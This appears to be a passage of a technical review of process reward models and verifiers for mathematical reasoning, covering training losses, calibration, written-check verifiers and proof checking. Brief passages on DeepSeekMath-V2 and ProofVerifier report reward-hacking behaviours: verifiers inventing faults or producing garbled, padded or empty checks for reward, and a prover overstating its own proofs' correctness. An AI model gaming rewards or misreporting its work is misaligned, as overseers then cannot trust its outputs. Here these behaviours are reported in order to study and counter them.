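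The results with the wrong question are evidence against their conclusion. A model that judged only the solution's internal coherence would do as well with the wrong question as with none. But with the wrong question, both Llama-based models gave slightly worse results than using no reward model, and the 7B PRM lost nearly all its benefit. Changing the numbers in the question also changed the 1.5B PRM's scores more than deleting the question did. These models evidently compare the solution with the question when they have one.

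Factors unrelated to reasoning can also change a score. Pan and colleagues point out that even a slightly altered text is probably new to the reward model, which helps explain why rewording alone can shift scores. A partial solution is also very unusual input for the model.

A test of validity needs to put an invalid step into an otherwise coherent solution, and none of these experiments does that. Perturbation tests by Tiwari and colleagues come closer. The ORM behaved much like the PRMs, so the weakness, to the extent that it is real, isn't specific to scoring steps. The experiments also included no verifier that reasons in text, so they can't show that the single pass causes the weakness.

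### Ranking the steps

A separate complaint, seen earlier with the flamingo scores, is that the usual loss treats the steps as independent, so it doesn't require the scores within a solution to be consistent with one another.

Li and Li's Process Q-value Model (PQM), published in 2024, was an early attempt to fix this. Its score $Q_t$ stands for the log-odds of reaching the right answer after step $t$, so a 50% chance is 0 and a 90% chance is about 2.2. They assume that a good policy usually continues correct work correctly, and that it reaches the right answer more easily from correct work than from flawed work. From this they prove that each further correct step raises the chance of success, because there is one less opportunity to go wrong, and that each further wrong step lowers it, because the policy has missed an opportunity to recover.

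If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the positions of the correct steps and $W$ is the set of wrong ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w + \zeta}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of correct steps, and the term for $t = 0$ represents the problem before any steps, with a score fixed at 0. The fraction is large when a correct step scores above the earlier correct steps and far above all the wrong ones. The margin $\zeta$ sets how far. With $\zeta = 4$, a wrong step competes as though its score were 4 points higher.

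This version of the loss doesn't rank the wrong steps against each other, although the theory includes a way to do so. All steps after the first error are automatically labeled wrong in the training data, and ranking steps with such unreliable labels made the model worse. For one policy, best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 was 40.2% with that ranking and 44.6% without it.

PQM's largest gain was on solutions from Llama-3-70B, where best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 rose from 39.8% with the usual loss to 51.4% with PQM at a margin of $\zeta = 2$. At that margin, PQM did slightly worse than the usual loss on solutions from two weaker policies. Raising $\zeta$ to 4 put PQM ahead by 2.6 and 2.0 points for those policies, but lowered its accuracy for Llama-3-70B to 47.8%.

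In the square-root example, PQM marks the sign error much more clearly than the usual PRM. But its first three scores are below 0.5, so the ordinary threshold rule would flag step 1 as an error. The sign error shows up as a sudden drop at step 4, and a user has to know to look for a drop instead of a low score.

### Conditional probabilities

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, retrained PQM and a plain PRM on the same data and found no consistent advantage for PQM. Across 20 best-of-N comparisons, PQM did better in ten, worse in nine and equally well in one. Their own method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is wrong given that all the earlier steps were right. The probability that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is then

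$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h_k)$$

and the reward for a step in reinforcement learning is $\log(1-h_t)$. The rewards for a whole solution of $T$ steps add up to $\log S_T$, so they tie each step to the final result.

For the flamingo solution, the PRM's scores of 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00 would correspond to $h$ values of 0, 0.81, 0.02 and 0. $S$ falls from 1.00 to 0.19 at the second step and stays there, and no later step can raise it.

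If a solution's answer is right, the training loss is $-\log S_T$. If the answer is wrong and the first error is at step $z$, the loss is

$$-\log(1 - S_T) \;-\; \log\left[h_z \prod_{t=1}^{z-1}(1-h_t)\right]$$

This loss is close to the usual one. If we write $1 - h_t$ as an ordinary step score $r_t$, both $-\log S_T$ and the second term above become the cross-entropy loss that stops at the first error. The only additional term is $-\log(1-S_T)$, which is never larger than the $-\log h_z$ already in the second term. So a PRM that trains only on steps up to the first error is already learning conditional probabilities. The complaint about independence applies mainly to losses that continue past the first error, and to systems that combine the scores without treating them as conditional probabilities.

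CRM beat the plain PRM fairly consistently, in 16 of the 20 best-of-N comparisons. The table gives some of the MATH500 results.

| Use of the reward model | Plain PRM | PQM | CRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-128, 3B Qwen-based model | 54.6 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Best-of-128, 8B Llama-based model | 47.6 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| Guided search, 7B Qwen-based model | 60.1 | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no answer check | 71.6 | 72.0 | 77.8 |

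The plain PRM and CRM differ in more than their loss, though. The plain PRM follows Math-Shepherd, which also labels the steps after the first error, and it rates a solution by its lowest step score, while CRM uses the product. The step labels remain essential. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the 3B model without labels for where the first error occurred, best-of-128 accuracy fell to 38.2%, below the 44.8% from majority voting. Adding those labels for only 10% of the available data raised accuracy to 47.6%.

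In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with CRM alone also beat one trained only on final-answer checks, which scored 76.2% on MATH500. The form of the reward mattered as much as the model, since accuracy was 71.4% both with CRM when the reward was $1-h_t$ instead of its logarithm and with the plain PRM when the reward was the logarithm of its scores.

CRM defines an error as a state from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. This definition suits short solutions that go straight to an answer. The loss makes the scores consistent by ruling out self-correction, so it doesn't suit a policy that tries an idea, finds a mistake and starts again. $S$ would have to rise after the mistake, and the formula doesn't allow that.

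### Does 0.8 mean 80%?

A score is calibrated if it works as a probability, so that 80% of the steps scored 0.8 are correct. If the PRM instead predicts whether the policy will reach a correct answer, the policy should do so from 80% of the partial solutions scored 0.8. Scores need to be calibrated when a system compares them to a fixed threshold or uses them to decide how many solutions to sample, but not for best-of-N, which depends only on their order.

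Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with how often six policies reached the right answer from the same partial solutions. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions with similar scores into bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{average score in bin } b - \text{success rate in bin } b\right|$$

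Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the bin and $n$ is the total. A value of 0.5 means the scores are off by 50 percentage points on average. The table shows results for three of the six policies, before and after recalibration. AIME is a difficult competition for school students.

| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
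| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. They shouldn't all be counted as miscalibration, because Qwen's developers trained the PRM to judge whether steps are correct. A correct first step on an AIME problem should score near 1, even if a small policy will almost never finish it.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the causes for PRMs that do predict success. Suppose policy $\pi_1$ supplied the Monte Carlo labels and policy $\pi_2$ is now using the PRM. If $q^{\pi}$ is a policy's true chance of success from the current step, the error in score $r$ is

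$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

More data and better training can shrink the first bracket but can't change the second, because the PRM gives the same text the same score no matter which policy will continue it. A verifier that wrote out its reasoning would have the same problem if it predicted success without knowing the policy.

Park and colleagues address the mismatch by tuning the PRM to the policy. They replace the scoring head with one that predicts a range for the chance of success, and train it on the policy's success rates from 500 MATH training problems. This worked better than standard corrections such as temperature scaling, which adjust every score by the same rule. A PRM that always predicted almost zero would match the tiny final error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, because that policy solves only 0.4% of the problems on a single try.

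Their application shows why calibration can matter. If each solution has probability $p$ of being right, the number of samples needed for a probability $C$ of at least one right answer is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If each independent sample is right with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one right answer takes 2 samples when $p = 0.9$ and 44 when $p = 0.1$. If the PRM's score is 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1, the system stops after two samples, which have only a 19% chance of including a right answer. With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the system took about one sample per problem using the original scores, and accuracy was 22.8%. With recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the 64-sample budget and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached with all 64 samples.

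Qiao and colleagues put several scoring heads on one network. A small second network weights the heads by their predicted reliability for each step, and a formula then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. On four benchmarks that combine images and text, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.257 to 0.186. Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for majority voting. Lowering the scores makes sense if the policy is weaker than the one that supplied the labels, but it could make the estimates worse for a stronger policy.

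Both studies compare scores with success rates. They leave open how many of the steps that score 0.8 are actually correct.

### A score without a reason

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't identify the mistake. With a score of 0.004 for step 4 of the square-root solution, you know where to look and can easily find the lost minus sign. But if the solution misses a case, a low score on the last line helps very little. You have to redo the check yourself to find out whether the classifier was right, and a policy trying to repair its solution has the same difficulty.

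A developer could add outputs for common types of error, such as "arithmetic" or "missing case". The classifier would still produce them in one pass, but it couldn't name the missing case or give a counterexample that someone else could verify, because both require generating text.

### What a larger model adds

Better losses and recalibration change what the scores mean and how consistent they are with each other, but they don't give the network more computation to work out a missing case. A larger model does, to some extent. Qwen's 72B model has 80 layers and its 7B model has 28, so the larger one can carry out longer derivations before giving a score. It has also learned more mathematics, and may recognise a standard omission that a smaller model would have to derive.

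But a classifier has a fixed number of layers, so some steps need a longer derivation than it can do in one pass, even if its training labels were perfect. This limitation is inherent to the classifier form, whereas a verifier that reasons in text can keep writing for as long as the problem requires. Asking the policy to show more of its work lets the classifier check long calculations line by line, but it doesn't help the classifier catch a case the policy left out.

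It is less clear how often this limit matters in practice. Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared their classifier, CRM, with two verifiers that write out their reasoning, R-PRM and GenPRM, on the same MATH500 solutions. Given 16 solutions per problem, CRM picked one with the right final answer 56.4% of the time, GenPRM 55.2% and R-PRM 51.2%. The two verifiers were released models with their own training data, so these differences may not come only from whether a model writes out its reasoning. The results do show that a single pass can compete at picking a solution with the right final answer, but they don't test whether it can find a missing case in a proof.

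## Verifiers that write out their checks

Generative PRMs are the main proposed replacement for discriminative PRMs, and comparing the two helps identify what causes the faults of discriminative PRMs. If a fault disappears when the verifier writes out its checks, it probably comes from the classifier form. Otherwise, it has some other cause.

### A skipped case

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an omission that should be hard for a classifier to catch. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that does not give another prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution notes that 19 is prime but never reverses it. It then finds that 32, the reverse of 23, isn't prime, and gives 23 as the answer. Two Qwen classifiers scored that step 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM, a generative PRM with seven billion parameters, wrote that the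 solution had not properly checked the smaller primes, and scored the step 0.05.

The team picked this case, so it shows only that a written check can catch such an omission. How often it does depends partly on training. For R-PRM, a 70B Llama model wrote four checks of each case from PRM800K. In each check, the model reviews the earlier steps, then examines where the current step's data come from, whether the step is consistent with the earlier ones, and whether its calculation is right. The check ends with "yes" or "no". The team kept the checks whose verdict matched the human label, then trained a 7B Qwen maths model on about 289,000 examples to write such checks.

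Next came a round of preference training, which also uses the checks that got the verdict wrong. Each training pair has one check $Y^w$ that agreed with the human label and one check $Y^l$ that didn't. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(Y^w) - r(Y^l)\right)$$

where $x$ is the problem with its steps, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The loss falls as the good check becomes more probable relative to the bad one. But "good" here means only that the verdict was right. A check that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning counts as good, which is the same weakness that final-answer labels have for solutions.

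R-PRM's F1 on ProcessBench was 65.2 before preference training and 70.4 after. A classifier that Zhang et al. trained on PRM800K, from a Qwen maths model of the same size, scored 56.5. (She et al. report 58.5, but the classifier's scores on the four subsets average 56.5.) Both models learned from the same human labels, but R-PRM also learned from text written by a 70B model, and it writes ten checks for every step. With two checks per step, it scored 62.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a classifier trained on far more data, scored 73.5 without writing any checks.

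Some of the gain from preference training came from R-PRM judging solutions more strictly. On Omni-MATH, the share of flawed solutions in which it found the error rose from 40.1% to 55.5%, but the share of error-free solutions it passed fell from 75.5% to 65.6%. The PRM800K classifier passed 86.1% of the error-free solutions.

R-PRM's advantage was smaller when it was used to choose among solutions. Picking the best of eight solutions with R-PRM gave an average accuracy of 49.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for both the classifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and majority voting. In guided search, accuracy was 49.4% with R-PRM and 46.8% with the classifier, but most of that gap comes from one 40-problem contest set, where using R-PRM led to four more correct answers.

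### Eight thousand labels

ThinkPRM, from *Process Reward Models That Think*, is the best-known evidence that generative PRMs need fewer labels. Its developers prompted a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, and sampled four checks per solution. They kept a check only if it gave a readable verdict on every step, all its verdicts matched the human labels, and it ran to at most 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which contain about 8,000 step verdicts. Fine-tuning a 14B model on these took an hour and a half on one GPU.

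The developers also tried a looser filter that only required the last verdict to match whether the solution's final answer was right. It kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for the strict filter, but a 1.5B PRM trained on the larger set was much worse at guiding search. Human step labels are thus still valuable for training a generative PRM, although developers use them to select its training text instead of training it to predict them directly.

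For comparison, the team trained classifiers from the same base models on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than these classifiers on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. On 100 MATH problems, search guided by the 1.5B ThinkPRM was about 5 points more accurate than search guided by the 1.5B classifier.

Although ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, it also chose solutions better than the classifier in other subjects. It led by 8 points on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice test, and by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. These leads amount to about seven of the 86 physics questions and nine of the 200 programming problems. These results suggest that written checks transfer better to new subjects, but generative PRMs did poorly in a separate comparison across 14 subjects.

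ThinkPRM and the classifier had the same base model, and the classifier was trained on nearly 90 times as many labels. But ThinkPRM used much more computation per solution, since its checks are usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. It also learned mostly from about a million tokens of reasoning by a 32B model, which the figure of 8,000 labels doesn't reflect. Its base models could already reason in writing, an ability that a classifier built from them doesn't use.

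### What the writing contributes

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by training two models on the same 23,000 examples, one with written checks and one without.

Their labels start from Monte Carlo estimates, with 32 to 128 continuations per step and the most on the hardest problems. If $q_t$ is the completer's success rate after step $t$, the step's relative progress is

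$$P_t = \frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}$$

and the step counts as correct if $P_t$ is at least 0.8. Suppose the success rate on the flamingo problem is 0.9 before the mistake with the painting and 0.375 after it. The ratio is 0.42, so the step gets a bad label, whereas an ordinary hard label would call it correct. On a hard problem, a sound step might take the rate from 0.10 to 0.09, and its ratio of 0.9 earns it a good label. The threshold has to leave some room below 1, because sampling noise alone can make the success rate fall after a good step. The final model's F1 was 75.2 with a threshold of 0.8, 72.3 with a threshold of 1, and 73.2 with ordinary hard labels.

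For each step, QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis in words and a short Python program to test the step. The team ran the program and fed the output back to the model before it gave its verdict. They dropped any solution where the model's verdict and the progress label disagreed on any step, which removed about 51% of the candidates.

GenPRM can write several checks of each step, then score the step by averaging the probability of "yes" at the end of each check. The table shows ProcessBench results for 7B models. The model in the top row outputs a single-token verdict without reasoning first, so this report counts it as a discriminative PRM.

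| Text before the verdict | Checks per step | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 60.0 |
| Analysis and program, with its output | 1 | 75.2 |
| Program only, not run | 8 | 61.5 |
| Program only, with its output | 8 | 66.5 |
| Analysis only | 8 | 79.3 |
| Analysis and program, not run | 8 | 79.9 |
| Analysis and program, with its output | 8 | 80.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the analysis in words. Running the program adds 0.6 points once the analysis is there.

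The 15-point gap between no written check and one check could have two causes. Writing gives the model more computation before its verdict, and training on written checks gives it much more information per example than training on yes-or-no labels. Separating these causes would require training a model on the written checks and then making it answer without writing, which this experiment didn't do. The further rise from 75.2 to 80.5 must come from the extra checks, because the model's weights are the same. A classifier can't improve this way, because running it again on the same text gives the same score.

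Classifiers can also score above 60.0. ActPRM, which Duan and colleagues trained on 624,000 labelled solutions, scored 75.0, almost exactly the same as GenPRM with one check. ActPRM used about 27 times as many examples as GenPRM, so on this benchmark a large supply of labels can make up for the lack of one written check. The 72B Qwen classifier scored 78.3, which was lower than the 7B GenPRM with eight checks, and a 32B GenPRM with eight checks scored 82.6.

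Written checks also give the policy feedback it can use to revise a solution, which a classifier's score alone can't do. Zhao and colleagues gave two policies GenPRM's analyses of faulty steps and had them try again. Average accuracy over four benchmarks kept improving with further rounds of revision, and the gains were larger than when the policies criticised their own work.

### Judges without step labels

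Some models check steps well without training as PRMs. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted reasoning models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B 83.7, compared with 78.3 for the 72B Qwen classifier. The two reasoning models had learned mainly by solving problems in reinforcement learning, with no step labels. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model the same size as QwQ-32B, scored only 49.3.

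The models in this comparison differ in both training and computation. QwQ-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the 72B classifier but writes a long chain of thought for each check. Still, the comparison shows that step labels aren't necessary for judging steps well.

Feng and colleagues argue that learning to solve problems also teaches a model to judge solutions. For each ProcessBench problem, they recorded whether a model could solve it and whether it judged the given solution correctly. Their counts give these rates:

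| Model | Correct judgements on problems it solved | Correct judgements on problems it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |

The association is strong, but it doesn't show that solving ability causes judging ability. Solutions to hard problems are also harder to check, which would produce the same pattern. On MATH problems alone, where difficulty varies less than in the full benchmark, the association for QwQ-32B was no longer statistically significant.

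A training experiment by Feng and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained a 7B Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on maths problems alone, and its ProcessBench F1 rose along with its accuracy. On the two easier subsets, F1 rose sharply in the first 80 training steps, before most of the gain in accuracy. They take this as a sign that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it can produce it. The early rise could also come from the base model learning to give answers in a usable form, without any improvement in its judgement.

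A verifier with a good average score can also fail badly on hard problems. QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to one competition problem and then judged them. It accepted 55, of which two were right. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its own solutions to the same problem, of which ten were right. Writing out a check doesn't help much if the verifier repeats the misunderstanding that produced the solution. Even so, Feng and colleagues got better results when these models ranked their own solutions than when the 72B classifier ranked them.

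### How written checks go wrong

Unlike a classifier, which always returns a number, a generative verifier may fail to return a verdict. When the ThinkPRM team prompted reasoning models to act as judges without further training, many of the checks contained no verdict that a program could extract. Some repeated themselves until they reached the token limit, and in others the model ignored the solution and solved the problem itself. Changing a few words of the instructions could also move F1 by 3 to 4 points.

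As a shortcut, a verifier can solve the problem itself and compare final answers. A different answer suggests that the solution being checked is wrong, but it doesn't locate the error, and the comparison helps only if the verifier's own solution is right. Feng and colleagues tested something similar by giving each model its own solution as a reference when it judged another solution. This raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 59.8 to 83.2 on grade-school problems, but only from 35.7 to 37.4 on Omni-MATH, where its own solutions were often wrong. The reference slightly lowered the average scores of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

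Fine-tuning fixed most of the formatting and looping problems. Before fine-tuning, a 14B model's accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones often ran to 7,000 or 8,000. ThinkPRM's fine-tuning shortened the checks and raised the 1.5B model's F1 by more than 70 points. A gain that large probably means the untrained model had rarely produced a usable verdict. The exception was QwQ-32B-Preview, whose share of invalid verdicts rose slightly. The team suspects this was due to the fine-tuning method, which changes only a small set of added weights.

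ThinkPRM still had two other faults after training. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1 because they come from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the model has already argued for one of them, so it can be overconfident just as classifiers can. It also becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong once it has marked one wrong. This would help on the flamingo solution, where the classifier gave scores of 0.98 and 1.00 to steps built on a false total. But if ThinkPRM marks a correct step wrong, it can go on to misjudge the steps after it.

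### Equal compute

Writing out checks takes a lot of compute. In figures that Liu and colleagues collected from other work, one generative reward model took about five times as long per sample as a discriminative one, and another generated about 900 tokens where a discriminative model generated one. These ratios alone don't show which kind of model is the better choice, because the time used for checking could instead go into generating more candidate solutions.

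Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, made that comparison on AIME 2025, using solutions written by a 32B reasoning model. The verifiers were Heimdall, a 32B generative model, and a 1.5B classifier. The classifier is an ORM, not a PRM, and it reads only the final write-up, without the long reasoning before it.

Writing 32 solutions took about $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the classifier added 2%, while having Heimdall check each one once added 155%, or about 76 times as much. Most of that ratio comes from Heimdall having about 21 times as many parameters as the classifier, which leaves a factor of three or four for everything else, including writing out the checks. The difference in waiting time is much greater. The table gives the average number of seconds per problem on one GPU.

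| Candidate solutions | Writing them | Scoring with the classifier | Two written checks of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 273 | 0.05 | 552 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.21 | 657 |
| 16 | 783 | 0.83 | 1,826 |
| 64 | 2,816 | 3.32 | 6,669 |

Choosing the solution that the classifier scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% from majority voting. Combining the classifier's scores with voting was more accurate than either method alone. Adding up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer, and choosing the answer with the highest total, gave 68.8%. Averaging the scores for each answer and subtracting a penalty for rare answers gave 69.1%.

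Montgomery and colleagues then compared these combinations with Heimdall, which they also combined with voting. With a budget of $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, enough to write about eight solutions, the combinations with the classifier were more accurate by 6.1 points. With twice that budget, they were more accurate by 2.5 points.

The classifier's headline lead of 15.3 points over Heimdall, at 13.8 minutes per problem, is less impressive than it looks. According to the timings in the table, that is only enough time to write one solution and have Heimdall check it twice, so Heimdall had nothing to choose from, while the classifier could choose among 16 candidates. At 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to check four solutions, the lead fell to 2.8 points.

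Beyond 22.5 minutes, or $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, Heimdall with two checks per solution was more accurate. With little compute, generating more candidates helps more than checking them, because no verifier can pick a right answer that the policy never wrote. As the number of candidates grows, each new one adds less and careful checking helps more. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with GenPRM on a set of contest problems, where majority voting was better for small token budgets and written checks were better for large ones.

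These results show why a scorer that needs little compute is attractive when time is short, but they provide little evidence about step scoring. They also don't isolate the effect of writing out checks, because the two verifiers differ so much in size. A smaller generative verifier would use less compute per check and might overtake the classifier sooner, unless its judgements were much worse.

### Checking whole proofs

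Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, because there may be no final answer to count. A verifier has to read the argument, and the flaw may be a gap rather than a false line. Recent proof verifiers write out their checks and give one verdict on the whole proof. They don't have to divide the proof into steps, and they can describe an omission without assigning it to a particular line.

DeepSeek built a verifier of this kind, although its R1 team had earlier given up on PRMs as a training reward. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025), mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score $s'$. During reinforcement learning, if its output had the right format, it received a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the mathematician's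 score.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its induction step fails. If the verifier overlooks the induction, invents a fault in a sound line and gives the proof 0, it still receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

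$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault now costs reward even if the score is right. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings, so the true improvement in the analyses may be smaller.

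The team then used the verifier's scores to train a model to write proofs. That model often declared its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. To counter this, the team gave accurate self-assessment 24% of the weight in the model's reward. As the model's proofs improved and their errors became subtler, the verifier needed new training data. For each new proof, the team generated many checks and used the meta-verifier to confirm any reported faults. A proof with enough confirmed faults got a low score, and a proof in which no check found a genuine fault got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

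The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, with experts marking the proofs. These results took a great deal of checking. The search for each problem started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. It could continue for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 of its checks.

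In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build such verifiers with less expert labour. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only the proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked a sample from each combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. The team discarded the combinations where people and models disagreed too often, which left 20,904 proofs. In the remaining combinations, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked.

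Training rewards these verifiers only for reaching the right final verdict, so even a random guess earns the reward half the time. Garbled or repetitive checks sometimes ended in the right verdict, and they became more common once training had rewarded them. In the cases the team inspected, the model's output often became incoherent within another 5 to 10 updates. The team now uses another language model to identify garbled checks and withholds the reward from them. These checks made up 0.6% to 2.0% of the outputs in one sample.

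The length of the checks caused a separate problem. If every check has equal weight in an update, short approvals gain too much influence, and the model drifted towards nearly empty checks. If every token has equal weight, long checks dominate, and the model began to pad. Yang and colleagues mix the two rules. For a group of $G$ checks, each token in check $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\eta}{G\,|o_i|} + \frac{1-\eta}{\sum_j |o_j|}$$

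where $|o_i|$ is the check's length in tokens and $\eta$ is 0.6. With one check of 100 tokens and another of 900, the first rule would give the short check 50% of the total weight and the second would give it 10%. The mixture gives it 34%.

On 238 proofs with human labels, training raised the accuracy of the 8B verifier from 71.6% to 76.8% and that of the 32B verifier from 72.5% to 82.4%. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6%. The trained 8B verifier rejected only about 57% of the flawed proofs, while its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 90% of the valid ones. Written reasoning makes gaps in logic, the most common fault, easier to catch, but this verifier still rejected only 56.8% of the proofs with such gaps, up from 42.7% before training.

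Neither project trained a classifier for comparison, so they don't show how much worse a single pass would do on proofs. A verifier that writes out its checks can still do poorly on unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues tested OPC-R1-8B, a generative verifier that another team had trained from the same 8B base model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs. On test proofs from its own collection, its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 70.8% for the base model. On Yang and colleagues' proofs, its accuracy was 64.6%, 7 points lower than the base model's.

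## From step scores to a verdict on the whole solution

The flamingo solution showed that a PRM's verdict depends on the rule for combining its step scores. The wrong answer scored poorly under the minimum and the product, but got the maximum score when only the last step's score counted. A badly chosen rule is easy to fix because changing it requires no retraining. Long solutions are harder to deal with, especially those in which the policy makes a mistake and then corrects it.

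### Matching the rule to the labels

Suppose a PRM is trained on correctness labels for the steps up to and including the first error. Its score for a step is then the probability that the step is right, given that the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every step is right, so four steps with scores of 0.9 give $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. The minimum is 0.9, which measures the weakest step but doesn't estimate the chance that the whole solution is right. The last score is also 0.9, but it doesn't account for possible errors in the first three steps.

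Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from each step, so they need a different rule, which is to use the last score. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The scores rise because less work remains after each step. No work remains after the last step, so the 1.0 is an estimate for the whole solution. Multiplying the scores gives only 0.12, because the earlier scores reflect difficulties that the policy has since overcome.

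Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team made this argument and tested it on PRMs they had trained on different labels. The table shows the PRMs' average best-of-8 accuracy on the seven benchmarks, compared with an average of 66.2% for majority voting.

| Training labels | Minimum | Product | Last score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, hard, 860,000 samples | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Monte Carlo, hard, 3 million samples | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
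| Monte Carlo, soft, 3 million samples | 63.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Human, PRM800K | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| Judging model, 860,000 samples | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

All four PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did best when the last step's score was used for the whole solution. Two of them beat majority voting with this rule, so their failure to beat it with the product rule was partly due to the rule. The PRM trained on human labels did best with the minimum step score. For the PRM trained on the judge's labels, the product and the last score tied, which supports the argument less strongly than Zhang and colleagues' summary suggests.

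The rule also affects which labels look better. The human labels beat the 860,000 Monte Carlo samples by 1.5 points when the rule takes the minimum step score, but lose by 2.0 points when it takes the last one.

PRMs from other developers follow the pattern less closely. Math-Shepherd's own PRM and two from the open-source RLHFlow project all learned from Monte Carlo labels, and none did best with the last score. With solutions from a 72B policy, one of the RLHFlow models scored 69.4% with the product and 66.6% with the last score, and most of that gap came from one set of science questions. The two EurusPRM models, which are implicit PRMs, lost about four points when Zhang and colleagues switched from the minimum to the last score, probably because an implicit PRM's reward for a step covers only that step's contribution to the total. The natural way to combine such rewards is to add them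 up, which the comparison didn't test.

Other experiments found smaller differences. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score did only marginally better than the product. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for those that output unrestricted numbers. A product wouldn't make sense for unrestricted numbers because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. Ding and colleagues got better results with the SCAN models by weighting each solution's vote by its minimum score than by picking the solution with the highest minimum.

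The theory is sound, but a PRM's scores often don't accurately estimate what its labels were meant to measure. It makes sense to test several rules for combining step scores on held-out problems before attributing poor results to the PRM.

### Why best-of-N misleads

These comparisons all use best-of-N, which counts only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer. This isn't a fair test of a PRM, because flawed reasoning can also reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions in which a 7B Qwen maths model had reached the right answer, and found flawed reasoning in 5.1% of those on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

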